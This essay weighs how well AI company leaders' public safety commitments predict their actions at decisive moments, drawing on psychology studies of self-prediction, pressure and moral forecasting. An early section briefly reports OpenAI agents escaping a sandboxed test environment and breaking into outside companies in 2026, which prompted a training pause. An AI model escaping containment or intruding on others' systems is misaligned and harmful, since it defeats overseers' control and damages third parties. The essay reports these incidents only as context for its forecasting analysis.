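# Predicting how AI lab leaders will behave at decisive moments from their stated commitments

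## What leaders say, what they will face, and why the two may differ

Leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies often say publicly that they would pause training, hold back a model, or even help a more careful rival if their systems became dangerous. Anyone forecasting AI development has to decide how much to rely on those statements. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made one of the plainest in November 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

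A forecaster can infer only a limited amount from this, because the condition is a belief held inside Anthropic, which outsiders cannot observe, and Amodei attached no test result or probability to it. He also did not say whether "stop" covers training, release or the whole business. In the same sentence he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and answers that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A forecaster has to estimate both how likely Anthropic's leaders are to conclude that safe AI is out of reach and how likely they are to stop if they do. A leader who sincerely intends to stop in that case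 might still never do so, because people with a great deal invested in a project are slow to decide that it cannot work.

In 2026, whether AI lab leaders would keep their commitments became a practical question. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition for an international way to slow development, saying that no company was in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September, Amodei endorsed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), though he thinks one made little sense in 2023. Two months later, and less than two weeks after its stock market debut, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Avery Lotz reported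 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Yet reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

### Decisive moments

A leader here is anyone with a real say over training, release or shutdown at an AI company, such as a chief executive, founder, board member or head of research. A decisive moment is when keeping to a safety statement would greatly harm the company and the choice is hard to reverse. Both conditions are necessary. For example, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is irreversible, but when nobody is competing, withholding them may do the company no harm.

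One kind of decisive moment is a dangerous test result while a rival is close behind. The result will probably be ambiguous. The employees best able to interpret it will be those who built the model, and every week they spend on it shortens the company's lead. Amodei estimates that leads among American companies are rarely more than a few months. OpenAI came close to this situation in the summer of 2026, when it paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for testing it (Alex Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

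A government ultimatum can push a company toward more caution or less, since officials may order it to withhold a model or to supply one without its usual restrictions. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A leader's promise to be careful does little to predict what they will do when the government and the company disagree about what being careful means.

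Another decisive moment is a struggle for control of the company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within a week. In a fight like that, people have hours to choose a side, and their choices determine who will interpret the company's past safety statements.

### Six kinds of statement

Statements about future conduct commit the speaker to different degrees. A hope commits the speaker to almost nothing. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expressed one at Davos in January 2026. When an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing, he answered "I think so" and spoke of "what I'd like to see happen" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). An intention is a plan the speaker has now, such as Anthropic's plan, which Lotz describes as experimental, to wait 14 days after training each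 frontier-advancing model before using it to research better ones. A self-prediction is a forecast of what the speaker would do in a described situation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs consumer AI at Microsoft, gave one when he said the company would not continue with a system "that has the potential to run away from us" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence*, 2025).

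A promise goes further, because the speaker accepts an obligation to act. Amodei made one in September 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. By November, he reported that the work had begun. In an if-then commitment, the speaker names an action and the condition for taking it. Sixteen companies made one in Seoul in 2024, when they agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). A legal duty is an obligation that a state can enforce. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

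In *A simple theory of promising* (2006), the philosopher David Owens distinguishes predictions from promises. Suppose I predict that I will join a demonstration tomorrow. I must not mislead you, I must have reasonable grounds, and I should warn you if I change my mind, but I do not have to turn up. If I promise to join, I have to turn up even if I give you timely warning that I have changed my mind. The difference is whether the speaker means to take on this obligation, so a speaker can decline it by adding "but I'm not promising".

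By that test, some well-known remarks are hard to classify. Bloomberg reported Suleyman's words as a pledge, though he may have been describing his own attitude. Amodei's "we would stop" is worded like an if-then commitment, but it is closer to a self-prediction because it lacks a condition that anyone else can check.

A more binding statement is not automatically better evidence of what a leader will do. Owens points out that a prediction can give more assurance than a declared intention. If my doctor says I will be in bed for 48 hours, you can be surer that I will miss a party than if I have only decided to stay away. Similarly, a company that lacks the chips to train a larger model is less likely to train one than a company that has the chips and has promised restraint. Even the legal duty under SB 53 leaves room for change, because a developer may revise its framework if it publishes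 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Four ways words and conduct come apart

A leader may be insincere, saying "we would stop" to reassure regulators or attract recruits without planning to do it. A forecaster who believes this should set the statement aside and work from the company's incentives. But as Owens notes, an insincere promise is still a valid promise, and employees or journalists can hold the speaker to it. The best check on sincerity is what the speaker has already given up. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is less favorable about the company's record in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He writes that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the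 near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes acts because others force it to. Forced acts should not count as evidence of sincerity.

A leader may also be sincere but wrong about how they will behave. In that case, data on how far people in comparable positions departed from their own expectations would help with prediction, but evidence of the leader's honesty would not. In *Promising Against the Evidence #1*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić describes how people who promise something difficult seem insincere if they don't believe they will keep the promise, and irrational if they do. Leaders can also turn out to be more cautious than they expected. Altman, long a leading advocate of faster AI development, called the July incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. A forecast based on his earlier enthusiasm would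 probably have underestimated the chance of that pause.

A third possibility is that the speaker meant the commitment and would have kept it, but the incentives or the facts changed. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) before it did, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, and that they describe the company as a much larger force in the world than it was.

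The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Thomas Hobbes's strict rule on whether new facts excuse breaking a promise: what did not prevent a man from promising "ought not to be admitted as a hindrance of performing". OpenAI gave the danger of a competitive race as its reason for making the 2018 commitment, so under Hobbes's rule the arrival of the race is a poor excuse for dropping it. To forecast this kind of gap, though, it is more useful to estimate the payoffs on the day than to judge the excuse, and to look for an escape clause, a provision that lets the maker drop the commitment in stated circumstances. Facts can also change in favour of caution. Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the July incident.

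Finally, the leader who made a commitment may no longer be the person who decides. Boards dismiss chief executives, founders lose votes, and a government order can take a release decision away from everyone at the company. A forecast therefore also has to cover whoever might decide instead. Suppose a leader would certainly keep her promise to stop, but has only a 60 per cent chance of still holding the decision. If any replacement would carry on, the chance of a stop is 60 per cent.

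### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on such statements does not require anyone to be lying. It goes like this:

1. Leaders make these statements in calm conditions, about situations that nobody has faced.
2. People mispredict what they would do in such situations.
3. Leaders are no exception.
4. Institutions such as boards, laws and outside evaluators do not correct the error.

Therefore the statements deserve little weight in a forecast.

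Even if people often misjudge themselves, a leader's statement that they would stop can still be evidence that they will. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is from a leader who would stop than from one who would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten leaders who would stop say beforehand that they would, and that six in ten of those who would carry on say the same. The ratio is 1.5, so the statement is weak evidence. If only one in ten of those who would carry on say it, the ratio is nine, and the statement is strong evidence.

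The claim that nobody has faced these situations was easier to defend before the summer of 2026. Since then, OpenAI has paused training after a real incident, and a government has frozen Anthropic's models. A leader who had said beforehand what they would do, and then faced that situation with the company's position at stake, would refute the claim outright. A pause that a company can lift when it likes falls somewhat short of that. Still, what Altman says after July 2026 about security breaches is better evidence than what he said before.

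Refuting the claim that people mispredict themselves would require studies that compare people's forecasts with what they actually do under real pressure and find that the two mostly agree. It would also weaken the argument if the errors were large but always in the same direction and of about the same size, because a forecaster could then correct for them.

Leaders might be more likely than ordinary people to do what they said they would, because they have practice in hard decisions, have advisers, and can rehearse. Evidence for this would be a record of political or business leaders carrying out their announced plans in a crisis much more often than ordinary people do in experiments. But selection could have the opposite effect, since the people who end up running a company in a race may be the ones least inclined to stop.

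A single clear case in which a board, a regulator or a company's own staff made a leader keep to a statement the leader wanted to drop would refute the claim that institutions never do this, but a forecaster would need several such cases to count on it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might provide one, since Amodei wants them to verify that the company keeps its commitments, though they could report a breach without preventing it. SB 53 might provide another, because it prohibits materially false statements about compliance. The weakened pause pledges are evidence for the claim. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called them "moving the goalposts", but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, so the phrase should be given somewhat less weight. The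 change in the companies' wording is easier to check, and it suggests that institutions let leaders rewrite a commitment before its condition is met. It doesn't show what institutions would do if a model crossed a threshold while the old wording was still in force.

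## Misjudging one's own choices in a different emotional state

The sceptical argument depends on the claim that people wrongly predict what they would do in situations they have not faced. Much of the evidence comes from people who predict a choice in one bodily or emotional state and make it in another. After a huge dinner, for example, people say they will skip breakfast, but the next morning they are hungry and eat as usual.

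Psychologists call hunger, thirst, pain, fatigue, craving and sexual arousal visceral states. Each pushes a person to satisfy a need or desire, and many researchers treat fear and anger the same way. Someone in such a state is "hot", and someone out of it is "cold". People in one state have trouble grasping what they will want in the other, which the economist George Loewenstein named the hot-cold empathy gap in 1996. He attributed it to the limits of memory, because we can remember being hungry, even hungrier than ever before, but can't make ourselves feel that hunger again.

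In *Thinking about Feeling*, Nordgren (2007) tells the story of the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who was addicted to opium. After a night of heavy use, Coleridge would hire porters with strict orders to keep him out of the opium dens. When the craving came back, he would hire more porters to scare off the first ones. Coleridge knew that he would want opium again, but he underestimated what he would do to get it.

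His mistake was a cold-to-hot error, in which a calm person underestimates how strongly a later emotional state will affect them. People also make hot-to-cold errors, in which a person feeling a strong emotion or urge assumes that their present wishes will last. Hungry shoppers, for example, buy food they will not want after dinner. An AI company's leader who calmly promises at a conference to pause training may underestimate how strongly a race will tempt them to continue. If the leader instead promises lasting caution in the week after a security breach, they may be overestimating how long their fear will last.

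The hot-cold empathy gap also affects predictions about other people. Helton and Register (2023), in *Hot-cold empathy gaps and the grounds of authenticity*, argue that we predict what other people will do by simulating them, and that we project our own current state into the simulation. They think this usually doesn't give us knowledge, even when the prediction is right. So a rested forecaster who asks "what would I do in her place?" about an exhausted chief executive is likely to make the same mistake the executive made in predicting her own behavior.

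### The projection-bias formula

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), turned the gap into a formula. They assume that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. Predicted utility, meaning how much a person expects to value something, then lies between its true future value and its value today:

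predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

The number a runs from 0 to 1 and measures the bias. At 0 the person predicts perfectly, and at 1 they expect to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose that stopping a training run is worth 50 to a leader whether she is calm or under pressure, while continuing is worth 20 to her when calm and 100 under pressure. Her a, the weight she gives her current valuation when predicting a later one, is 0.7. While calm, she predicts that continuing under pressure will be worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 to her. That is less than 50, so she expects to stop and honestly says so. Once she is under pressure, continuing is worth 100 to her, so she continues. She expected pressure to raise the value of continuing from 20 to 44, but it rose to 100.

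The same numbers illustrate the hot-to-cold error. If someone asks her during the race how much she will value pressing on once it is over, she predicts 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76. She expects that she will still want to continue, but once calm she will prefer to stop.

Her first prediction is wrong only because a is large. If a were below 0.625, she would predict a value above 50 for pressing on, and so correctly predict that she would continue. Loewenstein and colleagues give no general estimate of a, but they describe an experiment with coffee mugs that allows a rough one. People who owned a mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. If we treat prices as utilities, both guesses imply an a of about 0.45. With that bias, the leader would still be wrong about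 her choice if pressure raised the value of pressing on to 70, because she would predict 47.5, but she would be right if it rose to 100. A moderate bias therefore reverses a forecast mainly when the choice is fairly close, and even a biased person can often foresee giving way to overwhelming pressure.

Loewenstein and colleagues accept that using a single value of a for every state is too simple, because a person might predict thirst well and addiction badly. They also note that noise may be an exception to the rule that people correctly predict the direction of change, since people expect to get used to it but tend to find it more irritating over time.

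### Craving, hunger and embarrassment

In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), Michael Sayette and colleagues tested 98 smokers. The hot group went without smoking for 12 hours and then held a lit cigarette without smoking it. The cold group smoked up to the start of the session. Both groups named the smallest payment they would accept for putting off a cigarette by five minutes at a later session, when everyone would be craving one. At that session they could change the price. Nearly half of the cold group raised it, compared with a quarter of the hot group, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* (2008). Since that quarter set the price too low even though they were craving when they made their prediction, the difference in state explains only the gap between the two groups.

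Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, found errors in both directions. They offered 200 employees of Amsterdam banks, shops and other workplaces a free snack for the following week, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a chocolate bar. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of the same two times. Unhealthy snacks made up these shares of the advance choices:

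| | Expecting to be hungry | Expecting to be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

(Counts elsewhere in the paper give 44 per cent instead of 42.) People allowed for how hungry they would be, but their hunger when choosing also shifted the result by 16 to 22 percentage points. The choice and the setting were familiar, so inexperience can't explain the error.

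When the researchers brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again, and about 70 per cent of those who had picked fruit switched to an unhealthy snack. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure, a problem of changing incentives more than of self-knowledge. They do not count it as an empathy gap, because people who were hungry when they chose for a hungry hour switched too, and they already knew what that hunger felt like. The advance choices were still informative, since about 30 per cent of those who had planned on fruit took it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had not.

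Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, studied a situation closer to a leader's, in which people had to act conspicuously in front of others. They offered students $2 to tell a funny story to their class five days later. In the control group, 10 of 30 agreed. When the day came, only 4 of them were still willing, and none of those who had declined had changed their minds. Another 31 students answered just after watching a frightening clip from the film *The Shining*. Only 2 of them agreed, and none went through with it.

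In a second experiment, 33 per cent of 52 students who imagined being offered $2 to dance alone in front of the class said they would accept, but only 3 per cent of a separate group of 61 accepted the real offer. Among students who first watched a frightening or infuriating film clip, 12 per cent predicted they would accept, which was closer to the real rate. Van Boven and colleagues also asked 48 people at a gym whether they would do a similar dance for $5. Half of those about to exercise said yes, compared with 79 per cent of those who had just finished, when people tend to be less anxious and more confident. Nobody at the gym had to dance, so this result shows how a person's state shifts their prediction, but not how accurate the prediction is.

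These results support the claim that people overrate their own courage, but their predictions can still be useful. In the storytelling control group, all 4 students who were willing on the day had said yes beforehand, as had 6 of the 26 who were not. That gives a likelihood ratio of a little over four for a yes, though four willing students are far too few to estimate it precisely. A forecaster who took each yes at face value would have been wrong about 6 of the 10 students who gave one, but the answers were still the best clue available.

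The direction of the error also depends on the task. Van Boven and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people underestimated their willingness to sing the American national anthem over the phone. They suggest that singing to a stranger on the phone is less embarrassing than performing for classmates, and that people respond differently to a request for a favour than to an offer of money.

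In one of two higher-stakes studies that Nordgren describes, Jay Christensen-Szalanski found in 1984 that most of the pregnant women who intended to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds once labour began. Women who had given birth before were just as likely to change their minds. This fits the cold-to-hot gap well, though a changed mind does not always mean a failed prediction. Some women may have expected to want pain relief but hoped to manage without it, and some may have had a harder labour than anyone could have foreseen.

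The other study followed high-school smokers for five years. Among those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 per cent expected to be smoking five years later, and 43 per cent were. Among those who smoked a pack a day, 30 per cent expected to be smoking, and over 70 per cent were. Few studies of visceral states compare people's forecasts with their later behaviour over a period as long as the one AI companies plan for. But addiction changes people in ways that business pressure may not, so the size of the smokers' error is a poor guide to how badly executives will misjudge their own choices.

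### Sexual arousal and the replications

The best-known experiment in this field, reported in *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), is also one of the weaker ones. Ariely and Loewenstein gave 35 male Berkeley students questions about sexual behaviour, and 24 answered both when aroused and when not. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students' agreement that they would always use a condom with a new partner whose history they did not know fell from 88 when calm to 69 when aroused. Their agreement that they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no rose from 20 to 45. Their answers about whether withdrawal prevents pregnancy did not change. This suggests that people can become less willing to act on their knowledge of a risk without losing that knowledge, which would be troubling in a leader who offers an understanding of AI risk as reassurance.

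Ariely and Loewenstein did not observe any behaviour, and they say they cannot tell which set of answers was more accurate. Aroused students may just have been more willing to admit things. They may also have answered more carelessly, because only they had to look at pictures and report their arousal while answering.

Imhoff and Schmidt addressed several of these problems in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*. They played erotic or neutral recordings to men and women in two laboratory experiments, one with 84 participants and the other with 86. Arousal again raised both sexes' estimates of how likely they were to do risky or coercive sexual things. It had no detectable effect on their answers about breaking social norms in non-sexual ways, which counts against the idea that aroused people click at random or lose their inhibitions in general.

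Imhoff and Schmidt got those results after excluding participants whose reported arousal did not match their group, 16 in the first experiment and 19 in the second. With everyone included, the effect on sexual answers was smaller in the first experiment and no longer statistically significant in the second. *Love on the Brain*, a replication that used video clips with 91 men and women, also found a smaller effect than in 2006. The effect is probably real, but much smaller than the famous 2006 results.

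Whether arousal also affects other kinds of choice is less clear. Crosby et al. (2021) describe experiments in which aroused people took more risks at blackjack, which suggests the effect isn't limited to sexual choices. But all of these studies compare the answers or bets of aroused people with those of calm people. None compares a calm person's predictions with what that person later does when aroused, so they are weaker evidence about self-prediction than the storytelling experiment.

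Many of the central results also come from a few researchers. Loewenstein co-authored the smoking, embarrassment and 2006 arousal studies and helped develop the formula. Work from other groups, such as Imhoff and Schmidt's, therefore deserves extra weight.

### Why experience corrects less than expected

A leader who has been through a crisis may still mispredict how they will act in the next one, because people also misjudge how strongly a past state affected them. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (2006), Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld found that people underrate the influence of fatigue or pain once it has passed.

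In one experiment by Nordgren and colleagues, 40 Amsterdam students took a memory test with one arm in ice water. They remembered fewer digits than another group whose arms were in room-temperature water, so the pain did lower performance. About ten minutes later, the experimenters told the 40 that they had done badly and asked them why. Half put an arm back in the ice water before answering, and they rated the cold 5.4 on average as a cause. The other half, who were no longer in pain, rated it 4.4 and put more of the blame on their own qualities. Nordgren notes that the experiments show that explanations change with the state of the person giving them, but do not establish which explanations were accurate.

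In one experiment, 148 students, some of whom had just done a tiring memory task, judged why a fictional student had studied less than planned. The rested students blamed tiredness less than the tired ones did, even when the experimenters asked them to answer as if they were tired. In another experiment, people who had done the task for only 10 minutes still gave fatigue less weight than people who had done it for 20.

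People may find it easier to correct their predictions about slower emotional changes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite work in which healthy people estimated patients' quality of life better after thinking carefully about how people adapt to illness. This gives some reason to hope that a leader could learn to predict life after losing a race, even if not the panic of the week it happens.

Nordgren also found that being in the hot state can help people guard against temptation. Students could earn money by choosing a snack and not eating it for a week. Students who had just eaten tended to choose their favourite, while hungry students tended to choose one they liked less and were more likely to earn the money. By analogy, the best time for a company to set up safeguards against its own haste may be just after a fright, because a leader who feels sure of her restraint is less likely to think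 she needs them.

### From students and smokers to executives

None of these experiments compares what executives said they would do in a business crisis with what they then did. The Amsterdam experiment tested employees at work, but only on their choice of snacks. Nordgren conjectures, without data, that people accept 60-hour weeks because they underestimate stress and fatigue. The experiments on fatigue test how people explain behaviour afterwards, not whether they keep to a plan. A forecaster therefore has no measured error rate to apply to the head of an AI company, and has to judge whether the causes of the error are present in that person's situation.

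The most obvious difference is time, since a craving can pass in minutes, while a decision to halt a training run may take days or weeks, with sleep and calm hours in between. That should weaken any effect that depends on a burst of arousal. But the fear of losing a race can last as long as the race does, and exhaustion builds up over weeks, so a leader who waits a few days to reconsider may still not be calm.

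People can also misjudge their choices when the relevant state involves little arousal. The mug owners were not excited, but they still wanted more than three times what buyers would pay. In a related experiment, people who imagined owning a mug predicted a lower selling price than they asked for once they had it. A leader who has never possessed a model far ahead of its rivals may likewise underestimate how hard it would be to shelve one. Curiosity may have a similar effect. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate. Similarly, researchers who say they would stop before running a dangerous experiment have not yet seen the result that makes the next step tempting.

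Advisers and boards could correct a leader's error if they were in a different emotional state and the leader listened. But they may share the error, since senior staff are often just as tired and have their own careers and shares at stake. A calm outside director may believe a leader's assurances because the director finds the pull of the race as hard to imagine as the leader did beforehand. The participants in these experiments made their choices individually, so the results don't show whether groups do better. The embarrassment studies give some reason to doubt that they do, because an audience made students back out.

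It is also hard to predict how an executive's feelings will affect a decision. Fear of embarrassment stopped students from doing something bold, but a chief executive might fear announcing a pause that investors hate or releasing a model that causes a disaster. After the July 2026 breach, alarm pushed Altman towards a pause. The empathy gap is therefore a reason to be less sure of any statement made calmly, including one that the company will never slow down. Deciding which way to adjust the forecast requires knowing which fear will be strongest at the time. Fear of losing may be especially strong, because people tend to exaggerate how much a setback will hurt in the long run. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which assistant professors expected their tenure decision to affect their happiness more than former assistant professors reported that it had.

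The forecaster should also note the leader's emotional state when making a statement. If exercise can raise predicted boldness from 50 to 79 per cent, the confidence that follows a successful product launch might have a similar effect. What a leader says during a real incident is probably a better guide to their conduct in the next one, provided it arouses the same kind of feeling. Nordgren found that being in one visceral state, such as hunger, gave people no better insight into the effects of another. The students who watched *The Shining*, however, became more realistic about embarrassment, so emotions may carry over more easily than bodily drives, but the evidence is thin.

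*The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking* (2018) concludes that to know how someone will behave in a specific emotional situation, one should test the behaviour directly. Nobody can stage a real race to dangerous AI as a test. A company could run a realistic drill, with tired people, incomplete test results and a rival's announcement halfway through, but everyone would know that nothing was at stake. Smaller decisions with real consequences don't have that weakness. If a leader has held back a product for a month over a safety concern while a competitor was about to launch, that is better evidence of what they would do in a catastrophe than a calm answer in an interview.

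## Misjudging whether one would resist pressure or act morally

People also mispredict what they will do when acting on their principles is awkward, frightening or against their interests. The hot-cold empathy gap is probably part of the reason, but in many of these situations they also have to confront someone who is urging them to go along. A leader who says the company would stop a dangerous project is predicting that they would resist this kind of pressure, perhaps in front of investors, officials or colleagues.

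### What people expected of Milgram's volunteers

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he described as a study of memory and punishment at Yale University. Each volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. When a volunteer objected, the experimenter told him to continue, first politely and finally with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the volunteer still refused, the session ended.

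Milgram also described the experiment, without its results, to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults, and asked what they would do themselves. All 110 said they would stop at some point. He suspected that vanity influenced their answers, so he asked people to predict what others would do. The psychiatrists expected most people to stop by 150 volts and about one in a thousand to reach 450. In the first version of the experiment, in which the actor sat in another room and could only pound on the wall, 26 of 40 volunteers (65 per cent) went to 450 volts. In a version where they could hear him scream, 25 of 40 did.

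Milgram acknowledged that a description might not convey what the situation was like. But people who watched sessions through a one-way mirror also kept underestimating how far volunteers would go, so missing detail can't be the whole explanation.

The 65 per cent figure is one of many results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers in total, of whom 43.6 per cent reached 450 volts. When volunteers chose the voltage without orders, 1 in 40 went that high. When the volunteer only read out the questions and someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. The psychiatrists' forecast was much closer to the result of the version without orders, as if they had pictured a person deciding alone and left out the experimenter.

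Researchers still disagree about why the volunteers continued. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to recordings of 136 sessions and found that no volunteer who reached 450 volts had followed the memory-test procedure throughout. On average, these volunteers skipped or spoiled a step in 48 per cent of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question over the actor's screams. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the volunteers felt trapped rather than willing to serve science. If so, "obedience" may be the wrong word, but the forecasts of whether people would keep giving shocks were still wrong. The behaviour isn't peculiar to the 1960s. Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues found levels close to Milgram's in 2025, according to FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, a record of attempts to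 repeat the work.

### Refusing and reporting

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, used a milder request with 600 students at the University of Palermo. An experimenter told each student that he was planning a study of sensory deprivation. He said that people in his previous study had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations, that he had forbidden some of them to leave, and that his career mattered more to him than another person's safety. He then asked the student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting other students, without mentioning the dangers.

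One group of 100 only read about this and said what they would do. Five other groups of 100 faced the experimenter in slightly different circumstances.

| Situation | Share refusing |
|---|---|
| Prediction from a written description | 86% |
| Alone with the experimenter | 21% |
| Knew that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| Had just refused a dishonest request from a professor | 42% |
| Would also have to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
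| Sat with two students who refused | 76% |

These students had little to lose by refusing. The experimenter had already paid them, and they had signed a form saying they could withdraw and keep the money. Some refused for reasons that no one would predict from their principles. One student in the group with the extra meetings called the research useful and valuable, and refused only because of the meetings.

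Bocchiaro and Zimbardo ran an earlier version with Paul van Lange, in which Dutch students could also report the experimenter to an ethics committee. Of 149 students, 76.5 per cent wrote the message and 9.4 per cent reported him. Among 138 others who only read about the situation, 3.6 per cent thought they would write the message and 64.5 per cent thought they would report him.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo point out a weakness in comparing what people predict they would do with what people actually do. Asking "What would you do?" may alert people that something is wrong and that they should act, while a student in the laboratory may see only a pleasant man who needs a favour. That would explain part of the gap, and the same problem applies to predictions by AI leaders. An interviewer who asks whether a company would stop if its model became dangerous has already told the leader that the model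 is dangerous. In a real case, the leader would first have to recognise the danger, perhaps while a colleague described the test results as a minor problem.

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) cites two experiments in which people overestimated how firmly they would respond to wrongdoing. In the first, Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked sexually harassing questions. About two thirds said they would refuse to answer at least one. When 25 women faced the same questions in what they thought was a real interview, all answered. Women who imagined the interview expected to feel angry, but those who went through it were more likely to feel afraid. In the second, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues found that people expected a racist remark to upset them badly and to make them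 avoid the speaker. People who heard one showed little distress and avoided the speaker much less than others had predicted.

### People who cheated less than they predicted

People can also act more morally than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) offered students in Toronto $5 for solving at least 10 of 15 tedious sums. The experimenter said that because of a software fault, pressing the space bar would reveal the answer, and the students believed that nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. They looked up 0.96 answers on average. Other students, who saw the same sums one at a time and said whether they would look, predicted an average of 4.82.

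The students also wore sensors that they thought had stopped recording. Those who could really cheat showed more bodily arousal than those who were only predicting, and two of the measures together accounted statistically for the difference in cheating. Teper and colleagues infer that temptation triggers feelings that hold people back, and that people predicting their behaviour don't feel them strongly enough. The comparison included about 40 students, and the correlation doesn't show that arousal caused the difference in cheating.

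A later experiment provides better evidence about the cause. In *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, Teper, Tullett and colleagues (2015) gave some forecasters false feedback suggesting that their bodies were highly aroused. These forecasters' predictions came closer to what people in the test did. So changing what people believed about their own feelings changed their forecasts, as the explanation implies.

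The main finding also held up in much larger samples. In *Revisiting the moral forecasting error*, Bø and Sjåstad (2024) repeated the sums test online with 1,839 Canadians and then 1,381 Americans, after registering their plans in advance. In both countries, people who took the test cheated much less than other participants predicted they themselves would. The gaps were 0.69 and 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.98 in the original study. But they found no such gap with the "mind game", a different test of honesty in which people can lie about a choice they made only in their heads. The pessimistic error is therefore well established for one kind of cheating but may not extend to dishonesty in general.

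Participants in both countries also expected other people to cheat much more than they would themselves. If AI leaders are similar, each may underestimate how faithfully they would keep to a joint slowdown, and underestimate their rivals even more. This distrust could stop them from agreeing to one at all. The analogy is loose, because breaking such an agreement could be worth billions of dollars, while cheating on the sums was worth five dollars.

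### Which way the error runs

In *The ethical mirage* (2010), Tenbrunsel and colleagues try to explain why people usually expect too much of themselves. They describe a thoughtful, cool-headed "should" self and an emotional, impulsive "want" self, according to definitions quoted in Dent the Future's *Why ethical decisions escape us*. The should self dominates when people predict their behaviour, the want self when they act, and the should self again when they look back, so they remember behaving better than they did. A leader who once gave in to pressure might therefore remember resisting it more than they did.

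This account fits the obedience and reporting experiments but fits the sums test poorly, because people there were more honest in an emotional moment than in calm reflection. One could attribute the students' honesty to their want self, but then the theory no longer predicts which way people will err. A forecaster needs something more specific than the rule that people behave worse than they expect.

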